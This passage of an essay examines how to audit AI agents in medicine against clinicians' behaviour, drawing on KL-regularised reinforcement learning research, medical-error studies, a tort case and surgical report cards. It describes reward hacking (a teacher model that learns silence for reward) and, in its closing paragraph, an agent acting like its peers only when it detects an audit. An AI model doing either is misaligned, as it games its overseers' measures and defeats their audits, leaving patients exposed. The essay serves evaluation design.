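Nobody can list how likely doctors are to take every possible action, so a developer would train a model to predict what people do and then keep the agent close to that model. Companies do something similar with chatbots when they train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

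Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an agent can stay close to such a model and still end up far from the people it imitates. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent, reference) = Σ agent(a) × ln(agent(a) / reference(a))

Suppose no doctor would take a certain action, but the model was trained on too few similar cases to rule it out and assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes this action has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the model, but an infinite divergence from real doctors.

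A careful predictor must assign some probability to behaviour it has never seen, particularly simple behaviour in new situations. An agent seeking reward can exploit this. To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 per conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score and avoided the risk of an unhappy reply. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this only part of the time.

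Always doing something that the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations produces a divergence of about 10. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the agents' about 85–89% of the time.

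The silent teacher was rude rather than dangerous, and the theorem behind the experiment concerns an idealised predictor that no computer could run. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model. It uses every plausible theory of how people behave, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories allows, and asks a human for help where the theories disagree. An agent that stays close to this model would, with high probability, be at least as close to the people themselves. The researchers knew of no practical way to compute the model.

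An auditor who adjusts for case mix also relies on a model of people, which is another reason to have clinicians decide the unusual cases themselves.

### The right rate and the wrong patients

Even a perfect expected count can't show whether an agent refers the right people. Take the earlier 1,000 patients, of whom clinicians would refer 5% of the 800 at low risk and 30% of the 200 at high risk. Suppose 70 of the 1,000 have a serious illness that a specialist would find. An agent ignores their symptoms and draws lots, using the clinicians' two rates as the odds. On average, it would do this:

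| | Seriously ill | Referrals by clinicians | Referrals by the agent | Ill patients clinicians refer | Ill patients the agent refers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (800) | 20 | 40 | 40 | 12 | 1 |
| High risk (200) | 50 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 100 | 48 | 16 |

The agent's O/E is 1.0 overall and at each level of risk, yet it finds a third as many ill patients as the clinicians do. A percentage agreement of 84% wouldn't cause much alarm either, although Cohen's kappa is only 0.11.

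Real doctors can also test a reasonable number of patients but choose many of the wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital, where doctors decided whom to test for a blocked heart artery. They trained an algorithm to predict which tests would find a blockage that needed treatment, then applied it to patients who weren't in the training data.

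On average the tests looked worthwhile, at $89,714 for each year of life saved. But the cost was over $1.3 million among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and $46,017 among the fifth with the highest. Doctors also tested only 38% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk.

The doctors might have had good reasons not to test, since they could see things the algorithm couldn't. When the researchers added electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to the risk prediction, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG. The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. Of those in the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Common clinical guidelines recommend considering a test at a risk of 2%.

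Many of these patients never had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble, so it seems unlikely that the doctors recognised the danger but thought them too frail for treatment. Comparing the hospital's shifts provides further evidence, because doctors tested more patients on some shifts than on others. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average, but high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 32% less likely to die within a year.

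An agent trained to copy these doctors would have an O/E of about 1 and repeat both mistakes. An agent that replaced the wasteful tests with an equal number of useful ones would also have an O/E of 1. Pressing the doctors who test most to test as little as those who test least could do harm, because low-testing shifts skipped useful tests along with wasteful ones.

### When a whole profession is behind

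Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If most doctors do this, comparing them with each other won't reveal the error.

An American court faced a similar problem after two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale in March 1928. The weather bureau's twice-daily radio forecasts would have persuaded a careful master to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, so the court had to decide whether common practice excused the owner.

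In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand ruled that following common practice does not prove that someone took reasonable care. He accepted that what most people do is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He found no settled custom to overrule in this case, since one company did equip its tugs with radios.

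Hand even used other tug masters as a baseline. Four other tows had sheltered that day, and those masters who testified had heard a forecast. Hand considered this unusually good evidence of what a prudent master would do with the information. He treated informed peers as a guide, but he did not think that having many uninformed peers excused the owner. An auditor can make the same distinction by asking what clinicians decide when they have the full record.

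Courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors than to tug owners, and judged them by the customs of their profession. This is reasonable because judges and jurors lack the training to say whether a treatment was sensible, and after an injury almost any missing precaution looks obvious. Doctors also need to know in advance what the law expects of them. But this deference has limits. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), a guide to later cases that cite Hand, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington State court held that it could find eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession didn't require routine tests at that age.

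An auditor without medical training has similar reasons to start from what doctors do. But what doctors do also depends on how much time and effort a precaution takes, which can be very different for an agent. An agent with access to a patient's full record could read it before every refill, so matching doctors who approve refills with little review would be a low standard.

### Rare acts disappear in an average

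Suppose an agent handles 100,000 prescription renewals a year and agrees with doctors on 98% of them. Once in 10,000 renewals, it does something no doctor would do, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has just described heavy bleeding. This endangers ten patients a year but lowers the agreement rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A random audit of 1,000 renewals has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to review about 30,000 renewals.

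This problem is worse for agents that pursue a reward. Suppose a developer lets an agent shift at most 1% of its probability away from what people would do. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes reward within this limit will put the whole 1% on the actions with the highest reward, even if the developer knows exactly how people behave. If the reward is flawed, those may be the worst actions available. A limit on KL divergence is stricter, because the divergence is infinite if the agent has any chance of taking an action that people never take.

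An agreement rate is closer to the weaker limit, because a needless phone call and a fatal prescription each count as one disagreement. An auditor therefore also has to search for severe acts directly, for example by testing many cases in which a mistake could kill someone.

### Which people and which cases?

An agreement score also depends on who the humans are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested language models that graded summaries of news articles. Three experts and five online crowdworkers had already rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer could accurately report that the model agreed with people fairly well or not at all, depending on which group's ratings they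 used.

The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent with each other, so carelessness doesn't explain the model's failure to predict their ratings. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. A weak model doesn't explain the failure either, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. Making the model 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowdworkers near zero.

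The two groups seem to have measured different things. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, whereas the crowdworkers' depended on which article it summarised. Narayanan couldn't identify the cause. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. The study covers only one dataset, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that the members of a panel can agree with each other and still be the wrong people to ask, which the usual checks of agreement won't detect.

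The choice of cases matters just as much. Suppose an agent agrees with doctors on 99% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. Its overall agreement rate is about 97.6% if 5% of the test cases are hard, but 84.5% if half are. The agreement rates from Utah therefore depend partly on a drug list that leaves out many of the harder renewals.

### When the comparison becomes a target

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to improve the score. Hofer and colleagues showed in a simulation that doctors could improve their diabetes profiles by dropping a few patients. Public report cards on heart bypass surgery gave surgeons a reason to do something similar.

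In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied older Medicare patients between 1987 and 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which introduced detailed report cards in the early 1990s, with changes in other states. To detect patients whom surgeons had turned away, they followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was in this group.

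After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than the trend elsewhere would predict. By one measure, their hospital spending in the year before surgery was about 4–5% lower. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. They became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The effect on their death rate was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

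The report cards also had a benefit, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. A Duke University team found that older New Yorkers became more likely to have bypass surgery after the state began profiling. According to a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, the 30-day death rate after surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports that the share of New York's bypass patients who went to other states for surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, which doesn't suggest that surgeons were driving patients away.

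Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals within New York. A hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of its usual number, in the year after the state first named it as a high-mortality hospital. Almost all of this loss was among healthier patients, while the number of severely ill patients didn't change. The hospital's adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, probably in part because the earlier high rate was partly bad luck.

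These findings conflict less than they appear to. Better surgery and healthier patients would both lower the death rate among surgical patients. The number of operations can rise overall while falling for the sickest patients. And a comparison of hospitals within New York can't detect a change that affected all of them. I think the evidence that some surgeons avoided risky patients is good, but the evidence that the report cards harmed patients overall is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that nothing else changed heart care in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time.

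A survey described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* supports the first part. In it, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on a patient with a torn aorta and the same risk of dying. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for torn aortas.

The parallel with agents is loose, because the report cards scored deaths, not agreement with peers. But a developer who trains an agent on the audit's measure creates a similar problem. The agent learns to produce whatever the measure rewards, which may include the panel's mistakes, and its high score is then weak evidence of how it handles cases the measure doesn't cover.

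An agent may also be able to recognise a test, just as the surgeons knew which operations the state would publish. If it decides like its peers only when it thinks someone is checking, the audit will show only how it behaves under audit. An auditor can reduce both problems by keeping the panel's cases out of the agent's training and drawing the audit sample from real decisions the agent has already made.
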